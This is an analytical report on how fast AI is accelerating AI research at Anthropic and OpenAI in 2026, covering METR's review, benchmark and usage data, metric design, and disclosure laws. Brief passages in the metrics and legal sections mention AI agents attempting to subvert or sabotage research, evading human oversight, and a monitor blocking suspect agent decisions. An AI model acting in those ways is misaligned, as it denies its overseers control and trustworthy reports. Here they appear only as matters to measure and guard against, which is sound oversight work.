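METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, as of October 2026, not 80% of the extra progress over the whole year. That guess could be right even if the jump with Mythos had little to do with AI.

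If progress is twice as fast as before, the increase is 100% of the old rate. AI accounts for 80 points of that increase and other causes for 20, so without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives very different results at the ends of METR's range:

| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Pace without AI, if AI explains 80% of the increase | Effect of AI |
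| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.1x |

METR's central estimate implies that AI now increases labour nearly fourfold, using Redwood Research's rough conversion between faster labour and faster progress. Redwood Research's estimate for Mythos Preview was 1.55x. Newer models could explain some of the difference, but this would be a very large rise in about half a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong.

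METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detailed information. If the pace keeps rising, Anthropic's benchmarks may become less useful for showing it, because they are increasingly saturated.

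### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could state its broad conclusions freely, but it could not describe key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of the bottlenecks and forecasts it had examined. The public report also gives no separate figures for individual stages of training, so readers cannot tell which stages AI has helped most.

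METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. According to uncutnews.ch, the team still disagrees, though most of the METR staff who worked on the project now believe that the pace has roughly doubled. Publishing all the evidence would have let other researchers test the interpretations, though it might not have ended the disagreement. The public now has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal.

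Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he explained that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to withhold methods but a weaker one to withhold totals, such as how much training efficiency improves each year, because totals would show competitors how much progress is possible but not how to achieve it.

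METR had some incentive to be gentle because, as it acknowledged, criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still published a conclusion less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

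McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found this plausible for Anthropic's July models.

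### Tasks that are easy to check

All these estimates rely on tests with clear instructions and answers that a program or a model can grade. METR says it is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-specified work. It also says it may have overestimated the speed-up, for reasons that include the index's focus on checkable tasks and the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

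The index could also miss real improvements. METR notes that models' scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Scores on a fixed set of exam-style questions barely reflect a model's ability to solve open problems. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, which an average over a year would partly hide.

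Naam uses company data to argue that tests exaggerate progress on real work. From June to October 2026, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These data are closer to actual research than any index, but they come from a different company and cover only a few months. The forecast was also very steep, so progress could fall well short of it and still be faster than it was a year earlier.

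## How far usage data trail benchmarks, and when the order reverses

Anthropic's models began to improve faster around October 2025, and METR's estimate of the change came out thirteen months later. Toner and colleagues expect benchmarks to lead because models gain capabilities before a company's staff adopt them. This claim, from the CSET workshop, explains only part of the thirteen-month delay. Outsiders also have to wait until there are enough data to show a change, and then until someone publishes them.

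### Three delays

The adoption delay is the time between a model becoming able to do a task and staff routinely giving it that task. Staff may first need better tools, reasons to trust the output, and a new way of dividing up the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an example from software engineering (SWE) in spring 2026. Ryan Greenblatt gave models two projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of it. To get that much work from them, he had to write software that coordinated the agents and kept them from stopping early. He expected fairly simple improvements of this kind to make models considerably more useful than they were in ordinary use.

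AI companies probably adopt new models faster than their customers do. Toner and colleagues point out that the staff know the models' strengths and that the companies adapt models and tools to their own research. Even so, Claude's share of merged code took 15 months to rise from a few per cent to more than 80%. Slow adoption explains some of that time, but the models were also improving.

The measurement delay is the time needed to collect enough observations to tell a real change from noise. The publication delay is the time between a company obtaining a figure and making it public.

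Publication delays range from weeks to months. Anthropic published its staff survey on Mythos Preview within weeks, in the system card for Opus 4.7. It took about a month to publish the share of its AI R&D that Claude led in August 2026. But it published the February figure at the same time, after a seven-month delay, so outsiders learned of the rise only after it had happened.

A company can also be slow to publish its own conclusion. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the overall speed-up below 2x. In its stock-market filing in early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. That is weaker than 80,000 Hours' account, in which Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic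 has crossed it.

### One year of figures

The table below lists figures by the month they describe, not the month they came out. Forecasting AI Futures read the two index scores by eye from Anthropic's chart, so they are approximate.

| Month | Benchmark results | Use inside the companies | Reported or estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5: 50% time horizon of 4 h 49 min | No figure | Anthropic's heavy users: 2x |
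| February 2026 | Opus 4.6: about 12 hours; about 153 on Anthropic's index | Claude leads under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D | 16 Anthropic staff: 2x |
| March–April 2026 | Mythos Preview: about 161 on Anthropic's index | No figure | 130 Anthropic staff: 4x |
| May–June 2026 | METR's tasks become too short for the best models | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | No figure |
| August 2026 | No figure | Claude leads 26%; OpenAI's agents run 3.1 workdays per human workday | Anthropic: research as a whole less than 2x |
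| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 17 points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index | No figure | Anthropic: index rising at least 1.5 times as fast as before |
| October 2026 | Anthropic finishes training Model 4 | No figure | Users of the strongest internal model: 12x; METR: pace about 2x |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra reportedly finishes tasks that take people a working week | No figure | METR publishes its October estimate |

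This mostly fits the workshop's claim. Time horizons more than doubled between November and February, while Claude still led almost none of Anthropic's research. The share it led rose between February and August.

However, the table doesn't show how long the delay was. Benchmark scores and usage both rose all year, and two steadily rising lines can be matched up at almost any lag. Comparing the dates when each series began to rise faster would give a better estimate. Anthropic's index did so around October 2025, and the share of work led by Claude did so at some point between February and August 2026, which suggests a lag of four to ten months. This estimate is still loose, because the share counts only tasks above a threshold, and staff may have begun to rely on Claude long before the share rose.

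### How long a change takes to show

The measurement delay is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a company's index had been rising by 15 points a year and the slope doubles to 30. Individual models scatter around the trend by about 2 points, and the company finishes a new model every two months. The standard error of the new slope, which is the typical size of the error from chance alone, is

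standard error = 2 / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the date of each model in years and t̄ is the average date. Four models over six months give a standard error of 5.4 points a year. The slope has changed by 15, which is 2.8 standard errors, or fairly strong evidence. With three models over four months it is only 1.8, and many researchers would put that down to chance.

| Models since the change | Time covered | Standard errors if the pace doubles | Standard errors if the pace rises 1.4 times |
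| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 months | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 6 months | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 8 months | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 10 months | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 12 months | 6.6 | 2.6 |

A doubling takes about half a year to show, while a 1.4-fold increase, METR's estimate for all developers combined, takes about a year. Extra models help less than extra time. Even if the company finished a model every month, five models over four months would give only 2.0 standard errors.

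These figures are optimistic because they treat the old slope and the date of the change as known. Anthropic was in roughly the three-model position in April 2026, with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview spread over four to five months. Its estimates depended heavily on where it put the bend. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, about two and a half months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

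Usage records have a much shorter measurement delay than benchmark results, because a company logs a huge number of agent sessions every day but finishes a new model only every month or two. When OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in August, the drop in computing power for models of that class showed up the following week. The workshop's "trailing" data can therefore show a change in how people work sooner than a capability index can.

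### Faster progress before Claude led the work

Anthropic's index moved before usage did, as a benchmark measure should. But METR also uses the index as a record of how fast research was going, and for that purpose the order looks wrong, because use of AI should have risen first if AI made the research faster. Instead, the slope steepened around October 2025, and in February Claude still led less than 1% of the work. The mismatch is even larger than these dates suggest, because a model finished in October depends on research from the months before.

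One explanation is that the share of work led by Claude measures the wrong kind of use. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them. A researcher who directs every step but gets code written in an hour instead of a day is working faster, yet the Automation Index would not count that task as led by Claude. Another company measure, the number of lines merged per engineer, began to rise earlier in 2025, before the index did. A mid-2025 jump in the share of work in which Claude collaborated under close direction would be stronger evidence for this explanation.

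Something other than AI may also have started the acceleration, and METR thinks this is likely. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic did not publish the details.

By Cotra's argument, AI could still have become the main cause later. When research speeds up, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one takes more work to find. The number of human researchers keeps growing at about the old rate, so they need more and more help from AI to hold the new pace. The index could then rise in a straight line at twice the old slope while AI's contribution grew from small to large. In that case, the share of work led by Claude trails the start of the acceleration but still helps in judging whether the faster pace will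 last.

The date of the bend is also uncertain, as Anthropic's two fits show. Moving it from autumn to early 2026 would reduce the mismatch but not eliminate it. The first two explanations probably both apply, but Anthropic's redactions make it hard to say how much each matters.

### When internal data move first

Outsiders can see usage data before benchmark results because staff can start using a model as soon as the company has trained it, whereas outsiders can't test it until the company releases it or gives them access. Suppose a company finishes a model on July 1, staff adopt it within days, and agent hours rise by half by the end of the month. The company releases the model on September 15, and the first independent scores come out on September 25. A regulator who received usage figures on the fifth of each month would see the jump on August 5, about seven weeks before any public benchmark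 result. The company itself would still see benchmark results first, because it would test the model before its staff used it.

There is little evidence on how long this gap was in 2025. Participants in the July 2025 workshop confirmed that researchers often used new models before release, but Toner and colleagues don't say how long the gap typically was. One employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

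For 2026 there are some dates:

- Anthropic surveyed staff about Mythos Preview in March, announced the model on April 7, and did not release it to the general public at that point.
- OpenAI's researchers had GPT-6 Astra by August 7 at the latest, more than three weeks before its release in September.
- Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, and The Indian Express still described it as unreleased in early November, more than three months later.

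If dprkay is right that Model 2 has a public counterpart, the gap for that model was shorter. So the evidence suggests gaps of a few weeks to a few months. Without comparable dates for 2025, we can't tell whether the gaps are getting longer. The practice isn't new, since METR's chart also includes a 2022 Anthropic model that the company never released.

Toner and colleagues suggest that a company might wait longer to release its best model if research automation became important to its competitive advantage. They rate this delay as one of the easier indicators to collect now. But companies also delay releases for safety reasons, so a longer delay would be hard to interpret without knowing its cause.

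A short gap matters more when progress is fast. The recent trend in METR's chart is 29 index points a year, so a three-month gap hides about 7 points, which is almost the whole difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Outside evaluators can get around the gap if companies let them. In a pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between February 16 and March 16. The public has rarely benefited when the order reverses, because companies have usually published usage figures too late. By the time Anthropic reported that in February Claude had led less than 1% of the company's research, people had been testing Opus 4.6 for seven months.

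### What forecasters expected

Greenblatt is a good test case for whether an indicator helps people predict what happens next, because he published detailed forecasts and later explained which results had changed his mind. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research in autumn 2025, he extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR's chart reached that level by May 2026, when its tasks became too short to measure longer horizons.

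Anthropic predicted AI systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners by early 2027, and Greenblatt thought this about 6% likely. To make the prediction checkable, he wrote a timeline of what would have to happen first. Research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. By September, AI would also complete most engineering tasks that would take a decent engineer many months.

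Staff reports of 4x in March and about 12x in October were ahead of this timeline, but the tasks that companies could delegate to AI were far behind it. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Anthropic's prediction would have looked on course judging by the surveys, but not by the delegated tasks. The delegated tasks are the better guide, because respondents to surveys of this kind have exaggerated before.

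In spring 2026, about eight months before METR's report, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 and now expected it to be considerably faster. Two generations of models in a row had beaten his expectations on benchmarks and in other evidence, and he had seen agents complete very large software projects.

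Benchmark results helped warn one forecaster of faster progress. But he also expected a large increase in training compute to drive it, and METR later ruled out faster compute growth as the cause at Anthropic. He forecast only a modest effect from AI itself, 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### Discounted evidence or a missing link

Those who think the signal was there can point to the Opus 4.5 system card from November 2025, which stated that Anthropic's AI R&D tests were all close to saturation and that heavy users reported a median gain of 2x. A LessWrong user, wunan, was surprised that so few people were discussing this and quoted Hjalmar Wijk. Wijk suspected that the staff's figures were inflated, but he wrote that Anthropic had provided very little evidence to rule out an imminent, dramatic acceleration.

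A month later, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that public debate had focused on a supposed slowdown while the best measured time horizon had grown fourfold in a year, from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. Most of the improvement was in coding agents, which few journalists or policymakers used. thezvi similarly thinks that anyone who substantially changed their views because of METR's report had misjudged the earlier evidence.

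But people were partly right to discount the survey. It covered fewer than 20 enthusiasts, and METR's 2025 trial had found that developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

The other reading is that benchmark results did not determine how much research would speed up. In August 2025, METR (2025) noted significant disagreement over what measurements of AI R&D capabilities implied. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, fully accepted the benchmark results, with horizons growing tenfold a year. It still expected AI companies to double the speed of their internal R&D only around early 2028, when it expected horizons of about six months. METR estimated a doubling more than a year before that, when the best models could reportedly do about a week's work.

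Company data had the same problem. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a gain of about 40x, roughly ten times the 4x its staff reported. Greenblatt calculated that a true 4x gain would make progress 1.75 times as fast, which implies that a doubling would take only about 5x or 6x. Cotra estimates that it would take about 10x. She reasons that progress comes from training compute as well as research methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times, and somewhat more because good ideas get harder to find.

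The highest of these estimates is about seven times the lowest, even though all three assume that computing power limits what faster researchers can achieve. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark score for 2026 correctly and still not known whether to expect progress at 1.2 times or twice the old pace. The lack of a known relation between benchmark scores and the pace of progress therefore seems to explain more of the surprise than careless discounting of the scores does. METR's team, which knew the benchmarks better than almost anyone, had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to thezvi.

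The forecasters may also have been less wrong than they now seem. At the low end of METR's range, AI's own effect would be only about 1.2x, within the range Greenblatt expected.

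## Why company figures are hard to compare and check

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, and OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to determine which company has automated more of its research. Participants in the CSET workshop expected company data to be hard to collect consistently. Secrecy is one reason, but even companies that wanted to publish comparable figures would have to agree on what to count.

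### What counts as a task

To calculate AI's share of the work, a company first has to divide the work into tasks. Suppose a researcher asks a model to build a dataset, train a small model on it and write up the results. The model does the first and last parts from a short request, but the researcher directs the training closely. A company that logs this as one task would probably rate it AL3, so AI leads none of it. A company that logs three tasks would count AI as leading two of them, or 67%. If the training took 30 of the 35 hours, a company that weights the three tasks by time would get 14%.

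In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers sampled 20% of tasks each week, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 of them, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. In a random sample of that size, chance would typically change a share of 26% by less than one percentage point, but the choice of how to divide the work could change it much more. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) calls for more work on how to count and weight software tasks, and on how much human review a task can involve before it no longer counts as autonomous. Anthropic's two figures for Claude's share of lines of code, 80% and over 90%, show that even this count depends on definitions.

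The companies' safety policies also set different thresholds for dangerous levels of automation. Anthropic's threshold, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, is compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Anthropic's threshold is based on how fast AI progresses, while OpenAI's is based on how much a model helps researchers. If computing power limits the research, a company could pass OpenAI's threshold and remain far from Anthropic's.

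### Changing tools and teams

A reorganisation can change a company's figures even if everyone keeps doing the same work. Suppose a research organisation of 1,000 people runs agents for 3,100 workdays each day, or 3.1 per person. If the company moves 200 people who hardly use agents to another division, the ratio rises to about 3.9.

Surveys may also miss some of the most complete cases of automation. Chan and colleagues point out that once AI has taken over a task, researchers may stop mentioning it because they no longer consider it part of their job.

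To check whether the work itself is changing, Anthropic compared its tasks with a set from January 2026 and found no increase in entirely new kinds of work done by people, TecnoAndroid reports. This is weak evidence against the CSET workshop's "expanding pie" picture, in which such work keeps appearing. But the comparison covers only about half a year, and an automated classifier might put new kinds of work in existing categories.

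### Models that rate their own work

Claude models rated the tasks in Anthropic's index, so a bias in Claude's judgment could affect the result. Anthropic reported that less than 1% of February's tasks were at AL4, which limits how often Claude could have mistaken AL3 tasks for AL4 that month. If half of the tasks were really at AL3, mistaking even one in fifty of them for AL4 would have added a full percentage point to the AL4 share. So if the same model rated both months in the same way, such mistakes probably explain little of the rise to 26%.

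The error could still have grown if Anthropic changed the rating model or if staff began to describe their work differently. For example, an engineer who once wrote "I fixed the loader with Claude" might now write "Claude fixed the loader" to describe the same amount of help.

Comparing companies is harder still. If OpenAI built the same index with its own model as the rater, nobody could tell whether a difference between the two companies' results came from the research or from the raters. One solution would be to have the same model or group of people rate a sample of both companies' records, but an outsider would then have to read those records.

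### Privacy and trade secrets

Anthropic's index is based on Slack messages that staff wrote for their colleagues, and some presumably concern personal matters or other people's performance. Removing names would not always conceal identities, because it is easy to guess who in a team of three spent a month on a failed experiment.

Commercial secrecy is the larger obstacle. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. METR notes that some of Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

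The most useful breakdowns are often the most sensitive. A company can publish its total research spending without revealing much, but a breakdown by method would show competitors which ideas it thinks are promising. This may explain why companies publish so little detail.

### Incentives to look advanced or safe

Toner and colleagues suggest that companies may release figures selectively to support a story that attracts investors. A high rate of automation could help a company sell shares by leading investors to expect faster and cheaper research soon. Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing when METR reviewed its data, ETV Bharat reports.

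Chan and colleagues describe the opposite incentive, to understate automation for fear of government intervention. That incentive would become stronger if the figures had consequences. IFP, a think tank, proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI R&D. A company that passed one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications of AI. A company just below a threshold would have a reason to log its work as one large AL3 task instead of three smaller ones.

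Individuals have incentives too. Chan and colleagues think researchers might understate AI's part in an important decision to protect their reputations. Because incentives can lead to understatement as well as exaggeration, readers can't correct for them by assuming that every company exaggerates. METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, possibly out of caution, even though the company might have had commercial reasons to advertise it.

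### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track the extent of automation and its effects on AI progress and human oversight. They sort them by how a company would collect the data:

| Group | Number of metrics | What they cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental | 5 | Tests of AI R&D skills; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of oversight systems; tests for misaligned behaviour; computing power needed for a fixed result |
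| Survey-based | 2 | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | 3 | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisational | 4 | Headcount and performance of researchers; distribution of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions that AI may take without approval |

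Anthropic already publishes data related to the metric on subversion. Mint reports that the company's online monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. That comes to more than 21,000 blocked decisions. A monitor can block honest mistakes as well as attempted sabotage, and a stricter monitor would block more actions even if the agents behaved the same way, so this total is not a count of sabotage attempts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that subversion can be hard to distinguish from a misunderstood instruction.

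A company could measure how its researchers spend their time by recording their screens and using AI to sort the recordings into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI assistants and reviewing their output. It would then report the mean and median share of time for each activity. A large shift from researchers doing their own coding and analysis to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation.

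The metric could still mislead. If the time spent reviewing AI's work falls from twelve hours a week to six, the models may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking carefully. To tell which, the company would also need to know how many defects got through, which is another of the 14 metrics. The software can't record someone thinking about a problem on the way home, or measure how tiring an hour of review is. A change in the company's priorities could also change how people spend their time without any new automation.

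To show how its computing power is distributed, a company would report how much it uses for each stage of training, for evaluation and experiments, for its own agents and for customers. Growth in the agents' share, especially relative to customers' use, would suggest more automation. If the agents' use rises from 10 units to 20 while customers' use rises from 40 to 80, the company may simply have grown. But if the agents' use rises to 30 and customers' use to 60, the agents' use has gone from a quarter of customers' use to half.

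But that ratio would also rise if customers left, and fall if engineers found a way to run the internal agents with less computing power. Companies may also classify the same work differently. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates large amounts of output during training, which one company might count as training and another as running a model. Anthropic's published split between safety and other research covers only one week, July 13 to 20, so a large training run that week could have changed the result.

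**Capital share of research spending.** This is the simplest to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

If AI takes over work that people used to do, spending should shift from salaries to computing. An invented company shows how ambiguous the result can be:

| What happens | Computing | Salaries and other costs | Capital share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $6 billion | $2 billion | 75% |
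| Agents replace a quarter of the staff and other costs | $7 billion | $1.5 billion | 82% |
| Computing costs 50% more, with no new automation | $9 billion | $2 billion | 82% |
| Agents do more, and the remaining researchers earn more | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 75% |

Automation and a price rise both produce a capital share of 82%, and in the last row automation doesn't change the share at all. This is plausible because, as Chan and colleagues note, human labour can become more valuable until automation is complete. Delaney and colleagues recommend comparing only the cost of running models for AI R&D with researchers' salaries. This would exclude the cost of training runs, which can change the capital share a lot without any change in who does the research.

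Chan and colleagues consider the capital share highly feasible to report and only moderately sensitive. They rate the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively the company uses them.

They also acknowledge that many of their metrics are trailing indicators, so by the time one shows a worrying trend, there may be much less time to respond. Companies may define tasks and attribute AI's contributions differently, which would make comparisons misleading, and outsiders would find most of the figures hard to verify. The most important change might also look small. If AI did 95% of the tasks but people still had to choose the direction of research, automating that last step would add only five percentage points to the total, yet it might speed up progress dramatically.

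Delaney and colleagues, by contrast, call detailed reporting on automation a potential *leading* indicator of accelerating AI capabilities. These views are compatible, since a record of automation can appear after the automation but before the better models it produces.

### Shared methods and outside surveyors

Some of these problems would disappear if companies used the same definitions. Other developers could start from Epoch AI's public scale, which Anthropic's index uses, but they would also have to agree on how to divide and sample tasks and who rates them. For capital share, companies could start from standard tax definitions of R&D. The developer of the coding tool Cursor has proposed a standard way to label AI-written code.

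Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies pay outside organisations to run staff surveys by a standard procedure. This would have helped with Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6, in which the company followed up only with people who had given high answers. An outside surveyor could ask staff at several companies the same question and follow up with a random selection of respondents. Staff might also be more candid if their employer couldn't see individual answers, though they would still have an interest in the company's success.

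Researchers can make some estimates without the companies' cooperation. They can track headcount and hiring through LinkedIn, and estimate how much computing power companies use from what they spend on it. But these estimates are too coarse to separate agents doing research from other internal uses.

### Confidential reports and published totals

Governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and publish only industry totals. Chan and colleagues think this could work for the distribution of computing power, capital share, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and subversion incidents. Toner and colleagues describe a similar system in which the government gets details and the public gets a more general report. In the United States, companies can already share information voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with AI companies on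 technical questions.

Totals have drawbacks when there are so few frontier companies. If only two companies reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. An average can also hide a large jump at one company, which is the case that matters most. Suppose AI leads 10% of the research at each of four companies, and then one of them jumps to 50%. The published average would rise only to 20%, the same as if all four had moved from 10% to 20%. The public couldn't tell these cases apart, although the government could because it would have each company's figure.

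### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can inspect the original records instead of relying on the company's summary. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators as part of his call to slow AI development. TecnoAndroid reported that the evaluators would come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment.

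Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on November 5 that the work with METR on its assessment had begun well before that commitment and was separate from it, though he called the work a good illustration of why evaluators were a good idea. In that post, he announced no start date or results for the embedded evaluators.

Evaluators could check company figures and still be unable to publish them, since METR saw much more than it could publish. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers at least knew how much they had to take on trust. Similar terms would be valuable for the new evaluators, as would permission to publish a few agreed totals every quarter. An organisation working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI could also apply one method to both and, if the companies allowed it, compare the results.

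### What the laws require

According to Delaney and colleagues, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have nearly identical requirements for how developers use their own models internally. Developers must publish a framework, redacted where necessary, that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Before using a model extensively inside the company, they must consider whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule".

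Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company must describe what it does and then do it, but it has wide discretion over what its risk reports include. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks from the most capable general-purpose models, but it is unclear whether this covers internal use. Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not apply to internal use outside the EU. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific, but applies only to companies that sign it. Signatories must assess a model's capability to automate AI R&D as a source of risk. They must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop other models.

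As Delaney and colleagues describe them, none of these requirements makes companies report a figure for how much research AI has automated. The EU Code comes closest, but a company might satisfy it with a written description of its models' role. Toner and colleagues likewise found that the EU Code and SB 53 did little to make indicators of automation public.

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, to suggest what companies could report under all three sets of rules. It treats misbehaving models and malicious insiders as separate threats, and asks for evidence on the means, motive and opportunity of each. Automation figures come under the means of a misbehaving model, because a model that can do much of the research could also sabotage it. The suggested figures include:

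- the fraction of software tasks in the company's own code that the model can solve;
- computing power spent on experiments that AI designed and coded, compared with experiments that people did;
- staff estimates of productivity, with attention to the wording, the choice of respondents and how long they took to answer.

Response times are a simple way to check survey quality, since someone who estimates a year's productivity gain in four seconds probably hasn't thought about it much. Companies that leave out a type of evidence should explain why, and every report should include the strongest arguments against its conclusion.

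The guide also proposes a faster schedule than the laws require. It says a company should send a full update within 14 days if a new model seriously undermines its previous argument for safety, with quarterly reports to catch smaller changes that add up. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on April 7. A purely quarterly schedule could have missed that whole period.

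### The case against mandates

Some participants in the CSET workshop who had worked in government praised AI companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty to disclose information could make companies more guarded, because their lawyers would have more say over what to share. An engineer who now phones an official to say that a new model has surprised the team might instead have to wait for an approved statement. Officials could keep some of that candour by relying on informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships.

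Informal sharing depends on goodwill, reaches only the officials a company chooses to talk to, and does not produce a consistent series of figures. Toner and colleagues also suggest stronger protection for whistleblowers, because most existing protections cover reports of illegal conduct, and an employee might want to report something that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 includes new protections of this kind.

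A second objection is that legislators might choose a metric that soon becomes useless. A law from early 2025 could easily have required companies to report every quarter what share of their code AI writes. By May 2026 that share had little room left to rise at Anthropic, but the company would still have to report it, even if it had become more important to know whether people or AI choose the experiments.

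Mandatory reports could also reveal companies' methods. McCandlish argued for redacting METR's findings on the grounds that details of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The same argument applies to a government database. Delaney and colleagues also worry that misbehaving AI systems might get access to the reports. They still recommend giving regulators reports that are as complete as reasonably possible, redacting the public summaries, and putting information on insider threats in a separate confidential annex.

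The objection about leaks is stronger against detailed technical reports than against a few totals, such as capital share. The objection about outdated metrics applies mainly to laws that name a specific metric. SB 53 and RAISE avoid that problem by leaving the content of reports open, but two companies can then both comply while producing reports that nobody can compare. Delaney and colleagues encourage regulators or industry groups to publish standard templates, which those bodies could revise as the research changes without a new law.

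## Ways of combining the two kinds of evidence

Benchmark results and company data can agree or conflict, and each combination has more than one explanation. In this table, "high" means the evidence suggests much more automation or much faster research than before, and "low" means it suggests little change.

| Benchmarks | Company data | Possible explanations | Next measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
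| High | High | AI is speeding up research; both kinds of evidence mostly cover tasks that are easy to check; something else, such as more computing power, raised both | Computing power needed for a fixed result; expert grading of open-ended projects |
| High | Low | Staff have yet to adopt the models; the models do worse on real work than on tests; the developer tuned them to the tests | The same internal tasks, given to each new model |
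| Low | High | The tests are saturated or leave out unreleased models; staff overstate their gains; activity has grown without more finished work | Harder tests on the internal models; a count of improvements that reach the main models |
| Low | Low | There is little automation; the tests and records miss what matters | Recordings of how researchers spend their time; tests of planning and judgment |

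Naam finds that models at OpenAI and Google complete much shorter tasks at work than forecasts based on METR's time horizons imply, and that the gap is growing. If staff were merely slow to adopt new models, the gap should eventually close. A growing gap suggests that benchmarks overstate ability, although models could also be improving faster than staff can adapt to them.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by giving each new model the same set of old internal tasks. If a model did much better on them but researchers still gave it only short tasks, the problem would be adoption. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released less detail than OpenAI, so his conclusion may not apply to Anthropic.

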